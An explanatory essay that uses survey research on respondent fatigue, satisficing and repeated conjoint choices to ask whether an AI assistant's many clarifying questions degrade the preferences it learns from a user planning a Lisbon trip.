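# When questioning users degrades the preferences an assistant elicits from them

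## How asking more could teach an assistant less

An AI assistant can ask its user clarifying questions before or while it carries out a request. This is one method of preference elicitation, which means finding out what a person wants by asking, offering choices or watching what they do. Asking works only if the person answers with care. Survey researchers have documented for decades how people cut corners when asked many questions. More recently, other researchers have begun to observe how people answer questions from search systems, AI interviewers and agents.

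Suppose a user named Dana asks an assistant to plan four days in Lisbon with her mother. The assistant replies with eight questions. It asks how much the hotel should cost per night, which of four neighbourhoods she would like, whether she wants only direct flights, how full each day should be, how she would rate six kinds of activity from 1 to 5, whether to include guided tours, whether to include restaurant bookings, and whether she would prefer a room with a river view. Dana's mother has a bad knee, but none of the questions is about stairs.

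Dana may find the rating grid tedious and quit at question five, leaving the assistant with only four answers. Or she may stay and answer at random, tapping a neighbourhood name that means nothing to her because she has never been to Lisbon. Her answers may also lean towards yes, because yes is the easy reply to a polite offer, and the plan then fills up with tours and bookings she would never have requested. Dana also had no opinion about a river view until the assistant asked, so it is now spending sixty euros a night on a preference that its own question created. Her answer is hard to call wrong, since she had no earlier preference for it to misreport. Such answers may be common if Zaller and Feldman (1992) are right that most people answer political survey questions from whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds at that moment.

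### Why assistants ask at all

Dana's request is clear, but it leaves out the knee, which should decide half the itinerary. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecified requests like this one from ambiguous requests. An ambiguous request has several readings, which a careful reader can see in the wording. An underspecified request states its problem clearly but omits something needed to solve it, and nothing in the text shows the gap. Users seldom know what information the model lacks, and the model can guess and sound confident. Some of the missing information is about taste rather than fact. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark for travel assistants, includes preferences that the user knows but the assistant can learn only by drawing them out.

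Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their queries. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes long reports, and picked 203 cases in which the researcher had reworded a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final wording included information missing from the first. The first wording lacked the scope of the question in 45% of those 176 cases, precise terminology in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Because the study selected only reworded queries, the count is weak evidence of how often requests in general leave out needed information.

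How much missing information hurts depends on what is missing. When Wen and colleagues removed scope or technical terms from benchmark queries, the agents' answers scored markedly lower. Removing preferences lowered scores less, and often the drop was not statistically significant. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete task descriptions, unclear or missing goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to request information. More worryingly, when constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with the full description, but every finished run broke the constraints. Similarly, an agent that is never told about the knee will finish Dana's itinerary promptly, but the plan will have her mother climbing stairs on all four days.

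There is a good case for asking, especially about hard requirements. Judging by research reports, the case is weaker for questions of taste, which make up most of the eight in Dana's dialogue, but the comparison may not carry over because a holiday is mostly a matter of taste. The research agents in Wen and colleagues' tests mostly failed to notice that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. But *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's product documentation as evidence that commercial assistants now ask before they recommend.

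Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine travel agents and eight travelers for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*. The agents send new clients an intake form, but clients often ignore it or leave it incomplete; "people didn't really like filling out forms", one agent said. Travelers had trouble expressing their preferences even when they were willing. One could not turn her idea of a good hotel into keywords. Another ticked "nature" on Tripadvisor, found that none of the suggestions fit, and guessed that the category included beaches. The agents got further with questions that clients could answer from experience, such as asking about a memorable moment from an earlier trip, or asking a client who likes hiking whether that means paved paths or dirt tracks through the mountains.

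### Four steps, and how people skip them

*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes four steps in answering a question properly, on which psychologists broadly agree. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) had already set them out for questions about attitudes. To answer "How full should each day be?", Dana first has to understand the question (does "full" mean many sights or many hours on foot?). She then has to recall something relevant, such as the trip to Rome that exhausted everyone, and judge how full a day she wants by weighing that trip against her fear of being bored. Finally, she has to fit her conclusion into "relaxed", "moderate" or "packed". Each step can fail even when she is trying. For example, people tend to settle on one reading of a question and revise it only if it leads to an absurd conclusion, so a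 man who wants forests can tick a box that means beaches.

Each question adds to what survey researchers call respondent burden, the time, effort and annoyance of answering. In Krosnick's account, people agree to answer for many reasons, such as to express themselves, to be helpful, or to meet a course requirement, and a few questions may be enough to satisfy the motive. When more questions follow, people keep answering but lower their standards, giving an answer that seems good enough instead of doing the mental work an accurate one needs. Krosnick calls this satisficing, a word from the economist Herbert Simon. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) treats Krosnick's account as a useful supplement to the four-step account, which had neglected motivation as a source of error.

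In weak satisficing, the person goes through all four steps but does each one less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, the person skips recall and judgment, reads the question superficially, and looks to its wording for an answer that would be easy to defend. If the wording offers no cue, the person picks an answer arbitrarily. Krosnick describes a scale from fully careful answering, which he calls optimizing, through milder degrees of satisficing to strong satisficing. At that end, satisficing gradually becomes careless responding, which is answering without attending to what the question says.

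Krosnick names three conditions. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the person's ability and motivation rise. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write the theory as a ratio:

p(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. If they are all 1 and a question has a difficulty of 2, the ratio for a person with ability 4 and motivation 5 is 2/20, or 0.1. Halving that person's motivation doubles the ratio to 0.2. For a person with ability 2, the same loss of motivation raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. Tiredness therefore raises the ratio twice as much for the less able person, which is the theory's most specific prediction. The ratio can exceed 1, so it works better for ranking situations than as a literal probability.

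The number of questions enters the formula only indirectly, through fatigue, which is one influence on motivation. Krosnick's other influences include how much a person enjoys thinking, the importance of the topic, the interviewer's behaviour and the belief that the answers will have useful consequences. Difficulty includes obscure wording, hard recall, a rushed pace and distraction. On this theory, two hard questions could degrade answers more than eight easy ones.

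The shortcuts take recognisable forms, and they leave different marks on what the assistant records.

| Form | Strength | What Dana does | What the assistant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable option | Weak | Takes the first neighbourhood that sounds all right | A tilt towards a place in the list |
| Acquiescence (saying yes or agreeing whatever the question says) | Weak | Accepts tours and bookings | A tilt towards yes |
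| Status quo | Strong | Says "same as last time" | A tilt towards the existing arrangement |
| Same rating throughout | Strong | Gives all six activities a 4 | No differences to plan with |
| "Don't know" | Strong | Says she has no view on pace, though she has | A gap |
| Random choice | Strong | Taps any neighbourhood | Noise |

Whether the "first acceptable option" is near the top or the end of a list depends on the medium. In the studies Krosnick reviews, any order effect favours options near the top when people read the list on a page or screen. When someone reads the list aloud, the effect nearly always favours the last options, because those are still in memory. The same inattentive user could therefore pick an early option in a chat window and a late one from a voice assistant.

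The evidence for the theory is decent but uneven. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015. Task difficulty had a significant main effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. Thirty-two of the 141 articles found no main effect. Sixty-four articles looked at more than one factor and so could have tested whether the factors multiply each other, and 32 reported a significant interaction. Some forms fit the theory better than others. For order effects, 22 articles had results in the predicted direction and 6 had results against it. The split was 8 to 6 for acquiescence and 15 to 12 for identical ratings, which is close to no support. Journals tend to publish positive results, so the full evidence is probably somewhat weaker than this.

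Ability has the weakest support of the three conditions. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* concludes that researchers cannot clearly attribute poor answering to a person's cognitive ability, and that the survey and its items may matter more. This is fairly good news for anyone building an assistant, since the designer controls the questions.

### Noise, tilt and the look of effort

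The table mixes random error, which scatters answers around the truth, with bias, which pushes them in one direction. Suppose Dana's real limit is 120 euros a night, and each answer she gives equals 120 plus a fixed bias plus a random error of typically 40 euros. If the assistant averages n independent answers, the random part shrinks to 40/√n, which is 20 euros after four answers and 10 after sixteen, but the bias stays the same. If the wording of the questions adds 30 euros to each answer, asking sixteen times only makes the assistant more certain that her limit is 150.

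Pollsters can tolerate a lot of random error because they average over a thousand people. An assistant has one user and normally asks each thing once, so if the user taps a neighbourhood at random, the assistant uses that answer for the booking. Random error also hides patterns. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, point out that people who pick a point on a rating scale at random weaken the correlation between those ratings and anything measured on another scale, whereas people who pick it systematically can weaken the correlation, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. An assistant relies on such patterns to work out which features of a hotel drive Dana's choices.

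Researchers trying to tell when an answer is bad can easily see signs of low effort, such as a fast reply, a column of identical ratings or a "don't know". It is much harder to assess validity, which is how well answers match an outside measure of the thing in question. Of the 141 articles in Roberts and colleagues' review, 37 examined identical ratings and 20 examined pace, but only five examined accuracy and four examined validity, through such things as correlations with other variables. Very few measured satisficing directly. Most researchers assumed that satisficing had caused the signs they saw. When the signs did not appear, researchers usually concluded that nobody had satisficed on that occasion, not that the theory might be wrong.

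The effort an answer takes doesn't determine whether it is valid. Dana knows she hates early flights and says so in one second, while her answer about nature takes a minute's thought and still misleads. Low effort can even make data look better, as the title of *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* indicates. Somebody who answers 4 to every item is perfectly consistent, so a statistic that measures reliability by consistency will rate those answers as reliable.

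Krosnick and Alwin's own study shows that people who rate everything alike can obscure how values are related. In the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, interviewers asked about a third of the 1,468 respondents to rate how important 13 qualities are in a child, from honesty to good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Earlier research, in which parents ranked the qualities, had found that those who prized obedience put less weight on independence. In the full set of ratings, the correlation between the two values was only −.12. As Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who rated everything alike, it strengthened to as much as −.47.

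This may be a real preference that low-effort answers had hidden, as they conclude, but the procedure also excludes people who sincerely think that honesty, good manners and self-control are all extremely important. Keeping only people whose ratings differ widely will also tend to push such correlations downward, whatever those people believe. The benchmark is biased in the same direction, because a ranking forces people to put one value below another. Without an outside measure of what these parents valued, the study shows that low-effort answers can change a conclusion a great deal, but not which conclusion is right.

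### Two links that can break separately

The worry about assistants is that heavy questioning causes satisficing and that satisficing corrupts the preference the assistant infers. Either claim could be true without the other.

People may satisfice from the first question because they never cared, in which case asking fewer questions would not help. To show that the questioning causes satisficing, an experimenter has to randomly vary the number or difficulty of the questions and compare answers to the same item. Even then, a survey result may not transfer to an assistant. A respondent gets little from a survey, but Dana gets the holiday, which should keep her motivated, according to Krosnick's theory. In the General Social Survey, however, parents distinguished among the 13 qualities no better than people without children, though the topic presumably mattered more to parents.

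Showing that satisficing corrupts the elicited preference requires a different kind of evidence, an independent record of what the person wanted. A careless answer may concern something that would not have changed the plan, or it may match what the assistant would have assumed anyway. And if the assistant gives a careless reply to question eight very little weight, it is no worse off than if it had stopped at seven.

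That proviso separates wasted questions from harmful ones. An extra question leaves the assistant knowing less than before only if something else goes wrong. The assistant may trust the careless answer over a better guess. The burden of answering may make Dana's later answers worse, or drive her away before she mentions the knee. Or the question may change what she wants, so that she puts a river view she had never thought about ahead of the ground-floor room her mother needs.

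## Long questionnaires: experiments on fatigue and careless answers

An extra question can make the answers after it worse, but an ordinary questionnaire cannot show whether this happens. If people answer question 200 more poorly than question 5, they may be tired, but question 200 may also be harder or concern something they know less about. To isolate the effect of position, experimenters randomly assign people to get the same question, with the same wording, either early or late. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in knowledge, patience and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the question's position must be the cause.

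Fatigue is the most obvious reason a question's position could affect the answer, but there are others. Earlier questions may change later answers by suggesting ideas to people. People may also answer better once they are used to the format. Those who quit halfway never reach the late questions, so the people who answer them may be more patient than the group who answered the early ones. Presenting whole blocks of questions in several different orders helps with the influence of earlier questions, because the same topic no longer always comes just before the question of interest.

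### Signs of carelessness

Careless responding is also called insufficient effort responding or participant inattention (Bowling, 2016, *Your Attention Please! Careless Responding as a Threat to Data Quality*). Researchers can't observe inattention directly, so they look for signs of it, and each sign misses some inattentive respondents.

| Sign | Example | A careless person it misses |
|---|---|---|
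| Long run of one answer | "Agree" to twenty statements in a row | Someone who taps at random |
| Failed attention check | Any other reply to "Please choose 'disagree' here" | Someone who happens to look up at that item |
| Very short time | A reply faster than anyone could read the question | Someone who leaves the page open and makes tea |
| Contradiction | "Agree" to both "I like crowds" and "I avoid crowds" | Someone who picks the middle option throughout |

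Attentive people can show these signs too, for instance if they read fast or sincerely agree with twenty statements. Runs and contradictions also take many items to show up, so they are less useful in a short dialogue.

Bowling, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Will the questions ever end?*, found that the same people became more careless as they went through a questionnaire, which rules out the explanation that long questionnaires merely attract careless people. The evidence from varying questionnaire length is weaker. Gibson and Bowling (2020), in *The Effects of Questionnaire Length and Behavioral Consequences on Careless Responding*, ran two randomised experiments and found only some support for the idea that longer questionnaires make people more careless.

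Gibson and Bowling also gave some participants a reward or punishment to encourage careful answers. This consistently reduced carelessness but did very little to protect against the effect of length. Krosnick's theory predicts such protection, because a strongly motivated person can lose some motivation and still answer well. If the result carries over to assistants, a user with a stake in the outcome will answer more carefully from the start but may still get worse with each question, as other users do. However, interactions between motivation and length are hard to detect, so the protection may exist but have been missed.

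### Interviews in which "no" is the quick answer

The largest losses come from long household interviews in poor countries. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, interviewed about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, most of them twice, as part of a trial of cash grants. The interviews averaged about two and a half hours. They began with fixed sections on the family and its farm, followed by three blocks of questions in one of six random orders.

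Some of the questions were open-ended, such as how many times the person had sent money to others in the past month. On four of the five open questions, asking an hour later cut the number of items people listed by 26 to 64%. The effect was smaller for questions that went through a fixed list, such as 35 or so foods the family might have bought. The chance of reporting an item fell by 10 to 19% in four of nine categories, but hardly changed for durable goods and savings. Reported spending on food fell by 25%.

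The per-hour figures are extrapolated, because the shuffling moved the spending questions by only about 24 minutes, from roughly 91 minutes into the interview to 116. Scaled to that interval, the fall in reported food spending is about 10%. Even respondents who got these questions early had already been interviewed for about an hour and a half, so the results don't show what happens in the first ten minutes.

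The same project also included phone calls of 30 to 40 minutes, closer to the length of a session with an assistant. Shuffling moved the food questions by about 11 minutes in these calls, and a delay of that length reduced the number of foods people reported by about 9%. Most of the other outcomes showed no clear change. Jeong and colleagues also cite a phone survey in Ethiopia in which a 15-minute delay reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8 to 17%.

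The calls also offer evidence on why late answers get worse. "Did you buy eggs?" is a filter question, so a "no" skips the follow-up questions. Respondents had been answering the same questionnaire for more than a year and knew this. If they had been saying "no" on purpose to avoid the follow-ups, they could have done so from the start, and the question's position would have made no difference. Jeong and colleagues therefore think that mental strain is part of the explanation. But people may know about a shortcut and take it only when they are tired, so mental strain and deliberate skipping are hard to separate.

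In *Are We Done Yet?*, Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia (2020) randomized the order of people rather than topics. In 1,106 farming households in northern Ghana, one person described their own work over the past year and then, in random order, the work of every other household member aged 14 or over. Each job led to follow-up questions, and the whole block typically took under 20 minutes. For each place further down the list a person came, respondents reported 2.2% fewer jobs for them. Ambler and colleagues calculate that about 8% of all jobs would go unreported if interviewers used the order in which families normally list their members.

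Respondents left out second jobs more readily than main ones. Each place further down the list lowered the chance that a respondent reported at least one job for someone by 1.3%, and the chance of at least two by 4.6%. The losses were 10% for women and 5% for men. By age, they were 10% for people aged 14 to 24, 12% for those aged 25 to 34 and 2% for those aged 35 to 59. Families tend to list the young late, which explains part of the gap. But even at the same place on the list, respondents left out more of younger women's work, perhaps because they thought it mattered less.

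These group differences show that fatigue can cause bias, because a tired respondent may leave out some people more than others. The groups are made up of the people whom respondents described, so the differences don't show that women or the young tire faster. Similarly, when Dana answers for her mother, she may describe her own tastes fully but forget her mother's knee if the assistant asks about her mother's needs last.

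Interviewers also tire, and an assistant does not, so these figures may overstate what an assistant would lose. Ambler and colleagues checked for interviewer fatigue and found that the decline down the list was no steeper in interviews later in the interviewer's day. Jeong and colleagues could not separate interviewer fatigue from respondent fatigue.

### A test with right answers

Nobody observed what the Liberian families bought, so the early answers may have been too high and the late ones about right. Questions that test knowledge avoid this problem because their answers can be checked. Chernesky, Voia and Huynh (2026), in *I Am So Tired! I Don’t Know What to Do!*, analyse an experiment that the Bank of Canada ran in November 2020 with 3,893 people. The survey had about 50 questions and took about 20 minutes. Half the participants got three standard finance questions near the beginning,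 and the other half near the end.

| Question about | Correct, early → late | Wrong, early → late | "Don't know", early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 90.5% → 82.4% | 6.2% → 9.2% | 3.3% → 8.4% |
| Inflation | 69.3% → 64.1% | 22.8% → 20.8% | 7.9% → 15.2% |
| Spreading risk | 70.3% → 55.2% | 6.7% → 7.4% | 23.1% → 37.4% |

People who understand inflation at the start of a survey still understand it 20 minutes later, so correct answers probably fell because people made less effort. Most of the lost correct answers became "don't know". This is the least harmful kind of failure for an assistant, because the gap is visible and the assistant can use a sensible default or ask again later. The exception was the question about interest, where wrong answers also rose by three percentage points. Many assistants' multiple-choice questions offer no "don't know" option, so some of these people would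 presumably guess.

The Canadian experiment also has the best evidence on which respondents tire. Late placement reduced the number of correct answers, out of three, by 0.33 among people with a high-school education and by about half as much among university graduates. This fits Krosnick's prediction that a drop in motivation affects people with less ability more. It also fits the simpler explanation that graduates found the questions easier and so needed less effort to answer them. Age made no clear difference. Late placement increased "don't know" answers slightly more among women than among men, but the difference was of borderline significance. Chernesky and colleagues list women and younger adults among the groups that fatigue affects most, which is a stronger claim than these comparisons support.

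### Quicker and shorter answers on the web

*Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* (Galesic and Bosnjak, 2009) reports a web survey that varied the announced length and the position of the questions. According to *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025), fewer of the people invited started the survey when the invitation announced a longer one. The share who started was 75% for 10 minutes, 65% for 20 and 62% for 30.

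Respondents who stayed answered the later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly. They also skipped more of them, as Revilla and Hoehne (2020) note. Shorter replies to open questions probably lose information, but the other changes are harder to interpret. People may speed up because they have stopped reading the questions, or because they have learned where the buttons are. Researchers need to compare the answers with information from outside the questionnaire to tell which explanation is right.

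### Late answers that held up

*Stop With the Questions Already!* (Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone, 2022) reports two experiments, with 244 and 461 participants, in which people completed a questionnaire of more than 300 items. A random half answered one block of scales (sets of items that together measure one trait or attitude) at the beginning, and the rest answered the same block at the end. Each participant also recruited someone who knew them well, usually a romantic partner in the second experiment, to describe the participant's personality, attitudes and behaviour.

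This allowed two checks of validity. One was whether people's self-ratings matched the informant's ratings of the same trait, such as conscientiousness. The other was whether the ratings were related to things they ought to predict, such as the informant's opinion of how well the person does their job. On both checks, the scales performed about as well after 300 items as at the beginning.

The results are good evidence against a collapse in the correlation between self-ratings and informant ratings, but they don't rule out a modest decline. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in the early group and each experiment split its participants evenly. For a single scale, the correlation in the late group would have to fall to about 0.35 for the difference to be statistically significant in the larger experiment, and to about 0.29 in the smaller one. Using several scales makes the comparison somewhat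 more precise.

Hanson and colleagues also found little damage when they varied length instead of position. They sent 4,000 Austrian households a questionnaire of either 182 or 274 questions, which they said would take 35 or 50 minutes. Slightly more people returned the short version (38%) than the long one (34%). On the 121 questions common to both versions, people skipped an average of 3.2 in the short one and 3.4 in the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of 21 personal values, which came in the final section of both versions, varied as much in the long version as in the short one.

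Their check on validity was weaker than an informant's report because it compared two answers from the same person. They correlated two opinions about gay men and lesbians that should be negatively related, and got −0.58 for the short version and −0.64 for the long one. Both versions were also long, so people given the short one were tired too, and those given the long one may have been only slightly more tired.

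The most direct challenge to the Liberian and Malawian results comes from Bangladesh, where Rahman, Bloem and Bellemare (2025, *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare*) interviewed 3,931 people for about 75 minutes each. Some answered questions about 41 kinds of household asset five minutes in, and the others answered them after about 70 minutes. Each "yes" led to two follow-up questions, so people again had a reason to say no. Yet the early group reported only 0.155 more assets than the late group, on an average of 11.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported value did not differ clearly for any of the 41 kinds either.

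In subgroup comparisons, Rahman and colleagues found that among people in households of more than four, the early group reported assets worth 23% more in total. Among people with fewer than six years of schooling, the early group reported 0.36 more assets, which agrees with the Canadian finding on education. But these comparisons came after the planned analysis had found nothing, so they are only leads to follow up. Nobody counted the assets either, so the late answers may have been worse because people were tired, or better because they had warmed up.

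### How effort can fall while validity holds

Some of the disagreement arises because the same increase in carelessness can have a large effect on one measure and a small effect on another. Suppose attentive people's self-ratings correlate at 0.5 with their partners' ratings, and careless people answer at random with the same average and spread. If 5% of people are careless early in a questionnaire, the correlation for the whole group is 0.475. If 15% are careless by the end, it is 0.425. A researcher who counts failed attention checks would report that carelessness had tripled, while one who compares correlations in a few hundred people would probably report no difference.

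Scales also hide carelessness because they average over several items. If Dana's true answer to all ten items of a scale is 4 and she carelessly taps 1 on one of them, her average falls only to 3.7. An assistant that asks only once about the hotel budget has no other answers to offset a careless one. The informant experiments show that a scale can survive 300 items, but a single answer is more fragile, so the results are less reassuring for assistants than they first appear.

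The task matters too, since late answers seem to get worse most when a good answer takes work and the questionnaire offers an easy way to avoid it. In the household interviews, people had to search their memories for last month's gifts, and saying "no" or giving a short list ended the search and avoided the follow-up questions. In the Canadian survey, they had to do a little reasoning, which they could skip by answering "don't know". On a personality scale, by contrast, every answer takes the same time to give, so a tired person gains nothing by choosing one over another, and people know roughly how tidy or talkative they are without much thought.

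This would also explain the result in Bangladesh. People there had an easy way to save effort, but they probably did not have to think hard about whether they owned a bed or a bicycle. In Liberia and Malawi, too, reports of durable goods hardly changed with the question's position, while reports of food and gifts fell when the questions came later. Livestock is an exception, because animals are hard to forget, yet reports of them fell by about 10% per hour. Jeong and colleagues conclude that fatigue affects memorable and forgettable things alike. Their own null results for durable goods and farm tools suggest the distinction may matter, but nobody has tested it by randomly varying how hard the questions are to answer.

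### From three hundred items to eight questions

An assistant might ask between two and twenty questions. At the pace of the Canadian survey, about 24 seconds per question, Dana's eight questions would take a little over three minutes and twenty would take eight. In the Bangladesh experiment, the early group, whom the experimenters treated as fresh, reached the asset questions after five minutes, by which time Dana would have finished. Even twenty questions would take less than the 10 to 15 minutes that members of two German online panels considered ideal for a survey, in research that Hanson and colleagues cite.

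In the Canadian results, placing questions late lowered the share of correct answers by 5 to 15 percentage points. If the two placements were about 45 questions apart and the decline was steady, the share would fall by roughly 1 to 3 points after eight questions and 2 to 7 after twenty. The true loss from fatigue over so few questions could be close to zero if people stay fresh for the first ten minutes and decline only afterwards. None of these experiments measured the decline question by question from the start, so it is unknown how quickly answers worsen over the number of questions an assistant might ask.

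Assistants might also do worse than the projection. The Austrian participants received 5 euros in advance and a voucher for another 10 or 25 at the end, and they knew roughly how long the questionnaire would take. Dana did not agree to a questionnaire. She asked for a plan, and every question delays it. She may lose patience long before she loses concentration, and she can leave at any moment, as more than a tenth of the Austrians who started online did. Some of the assistant's questions are also hard, such as those asking her to choose between neighbourhoods she has never seen, and repeated choices like these may tire people at a different rate from ratings and recall.

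Repetition could matter more than the number of questions. In Ghana, respondents reported about 7% fewer jobs for the second person on the random list than for the first, although the evidence for this drop is borderline. If it is real, people began to shorten their answers as soon as they saw the same set of questions repeated. An assistant that asks about pace, meals, tours and transport for each of the four days in Lisbon would create the same repetition with only sixteen questions. Jeong and colleagues recommend putting the most important questions as early as possible. For Dana, the assistant would ask what her mother can manage on foot before asking about tours or the view from the room.

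## Repeated choices between options: how many before answers get worse

An assistant can also learn what Dana wants by showing her two hotels, asking which she prefers, and then showing her two more. Each answer takes one tap, but the format is very repetitive, and the interviews in Ghana suggest that repetition may lead people to cut corners early. Market researchers and social scientists have used this format in conjoint experiments since the 1970s, so there is a good deal of evidence on how long people can keep answering carefully.

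In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options, each described by a list of attributes. A computer fills in the attributes at random, as in this pair:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| View | Ocean | Mountains |
| Bed | Queen, with a large couch | King, with a small couch |
| Internet | Fast, for a fee | Standard, free |
| Floor | Top | Gym and spa |

If Dana picks Room B, she may want the free internet, the king bed or the mountains, so we learn little from one choice. Over thousands of random pairs, though, rooms with ocean views and rooms with mountain views are equally good on average in other respects. If people pick 59% of the ocean-view rooms they see and 41% of the mountain-view rooms, the difference of 18 percentage points must come from the view. Researchers call this difference the average marginal component effect. It is how much changing one attribute changes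 the chance that people choose an option, averaged over all the people and all the combinations of the other attributes.

### Thirty pairs of candidates

In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates for US president 30 times in a row. They recruited 4,921 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and paid them $1.25 each. Every description included the candidate's education and party, plus 2 to 18 other attributes. If people tire and stop reading the descriptions, education and party should have less effect on their later choices.

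| Effect, in percentage points | 1st pair | 2nd pair | 30th pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Party | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |

Most of the decline came between the first pair and the second, which is too soon for fatigue to explain it. People may have read the first table closely and then settled on the few attributes they cared about. The effects hardly changed over the next 28 pairs, and almost nobody dropped out. The results were similar among 1,613 members of a commercial panel, Survey Sampling International (SSI), who take fewer surveys than people on Mechanical Turk.

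This test could miss one kind of satisficing, because a bored person who always picks their own party's candidate would keep the effect of party high to the end. But education, age, military service and policy positions also kept their effects, so people were probably still weighing several things at the thirtieth pair.

### Longer descriptions

An assistant also has to decide how much to include about each option. Suppose its hotel descriptions don't mention lifts. Dana keeps choosing modern hotels because she assumes they have lifts, and the assistant concludes that she likes modern buildings. Once the descriptions mention lifts, the age of the building stops affecting her choices. She was answering just as carefully before, but the apparent effect of a modern building included her preference for a lift. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, call this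 problem masking. Adding attributes reduces masking but makes the task harder, which may lead to satisficing.

An effect may shrink for either reason when descriptions get longer, so an experimenter who only lengthens them can't tell which reason is responsible. Bansak and colleagues therefore ran their study in two stages. They first showed 2,489 people a Senate candidate's party, age and positions on same-sex marriage and health care, and asked them to guess other facts, such as which 19th-century president the candidate was related to. They kept a fact as a "filler" only if none of the four core attributes shifted people's guesses by more than 7 percentage points, which left five of the 16 facts.

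In the second stage, new participants each compared 15 pairs of candidates. Everyone saw the four core attributes plus a randomly assigned number of fillers. For example, people do not use a candidate's party to guess whether the candidate has a famous relative, so adding that fact should not change what they infer from party. If the effect of party shrinks anyway, masking is not the reason. The longest descriptions had up to 35 fillers, so the researchers had to include some that they had not tested but expected to be unrelated to the core attributes.

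They then repeated the study with hotel rooms, using up to 18 fillers that people might care about, such as what the pillows are made of.

| Choice and sample | Attribute | Effect without fillers | Effect with fillers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, Mechanical Turk | Respondent's own party | 19.8 | 14.7 (lowest point) | 26% |
| | Agrees on same-sex marriage | 22.8 | 19.0 (lowest point) | 17% |
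| Senate, SSI | Respondent's own party | 19.7 | 14.6 (25 fillers) | 26% |
| | Agrees on same-sex marriage | 19.0 | 12.2 (35 fillers) | 36% |
| | Agrees on health care | 14.6 | 9.0 (25 fillers) | 38% |
| Hotel, Mechanical Turk | Ocean view | 17.5 | 8.2 (18 fillers) | 53% |
| | King bed, small couch | 9.8 | 3.7 (18 fillers) | 62% |
| | Internet for a fee | −30.3 | −13.1 (18 fillers) | 57% |

People coped well with irrelevant facts about politicians. Some of the Senate losses are a little overstated because they compare the starting point with the lowest of several noisy estimates. In the longest hotel descriptions, every attribute that had mattered lost more than half its effect, so Bansak and colleagues' conclusion that the core attributes kept most of their effect does not hold there. With six fillers, or ten attributes in all, the hotel attributes kept at least two-thirds of their effect,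 and political science studies rarely use more than ten attributes.

The hotel losses may not be due to satisficing, however, because a perfectly attentive person would show similar losses. Suppose Dana cares equally about every attribute, each is good or bad with equal chance, and she picks the room with more good attributes, tossing a coin if they tie. With four attributes, a good view raises a room's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points. With 22 attributes, it raises that chance by only 12 points, because the other 21 usually determine which room she picks. The view's effect therefore falls by 56% even though Dana pays full attention throughout.

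Pillows probably matter less than the view, so the true dilution would be smaller than in this example, but it could still explain a good part of the result. Bansak and colleagues note that the effects on room ratings shrank much as the effects on choices did, and infer that the limits of the answer scale are an unlikely cause. This doesn't rule out dilution, because people rating rooms on a fixed scale must also spread that scale over more attributes. The Senate fillers mattered to hardly anyone, so the Senate losses of 17 to 38% are a better guide to how much satisficing long descriptions cause.

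### How wrong choices shrink an effect

Inattention shrinks these effects because someone who ignores the descriptions picks ocean-view and mountain-view rooms equally often. If a fifth of choices are random, an effect of 17.5 points falls to 14.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured how often people contradict themselves. They repeated eight published conjoint studies with new participants and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. After choosing between five pairs of options, each person saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. Depending on the study, only 73 to 81% of people made the same choice both times, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Across all of the team's surveys, none of the 9,472 participants reported noticing the repetition.

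Suppose each choice has a probability τ of being the opposite of what the person prefers. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Agreement of 75% gives a τ of about 0.15, so roughly one choice in seven is wrong. These errors shrink the measured effect to 1 − 2τ times its true size, about 0.7 here, so a true effect of 25 points appears as less than 18. This assumes that errors are independent of each other and equally likely whichever option the person prefers.

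People made many errors from the beginning and not many more later on, so the steady results over 30 pairs do not mean that the answers were accurate. An assistant that asks Dana to compare two hotels once and books the one she picks might get her preference wrong one time in seven, even if she is paying attention.

People answer ordinary survey questions more consistently than they choose between options. When Clayton and colleagues questioned the same people about a week apart, 87 to 97% gave the same answer to ordinary questions about party and policy, compared with 79.5% for choices between candidates. They still expect the ordinary questions to be less valid, because such questions let people avoid trade-offs. For example, Dana can sincerely say that she likes sea views every time she is asked, yet be unwilling to pay for one.

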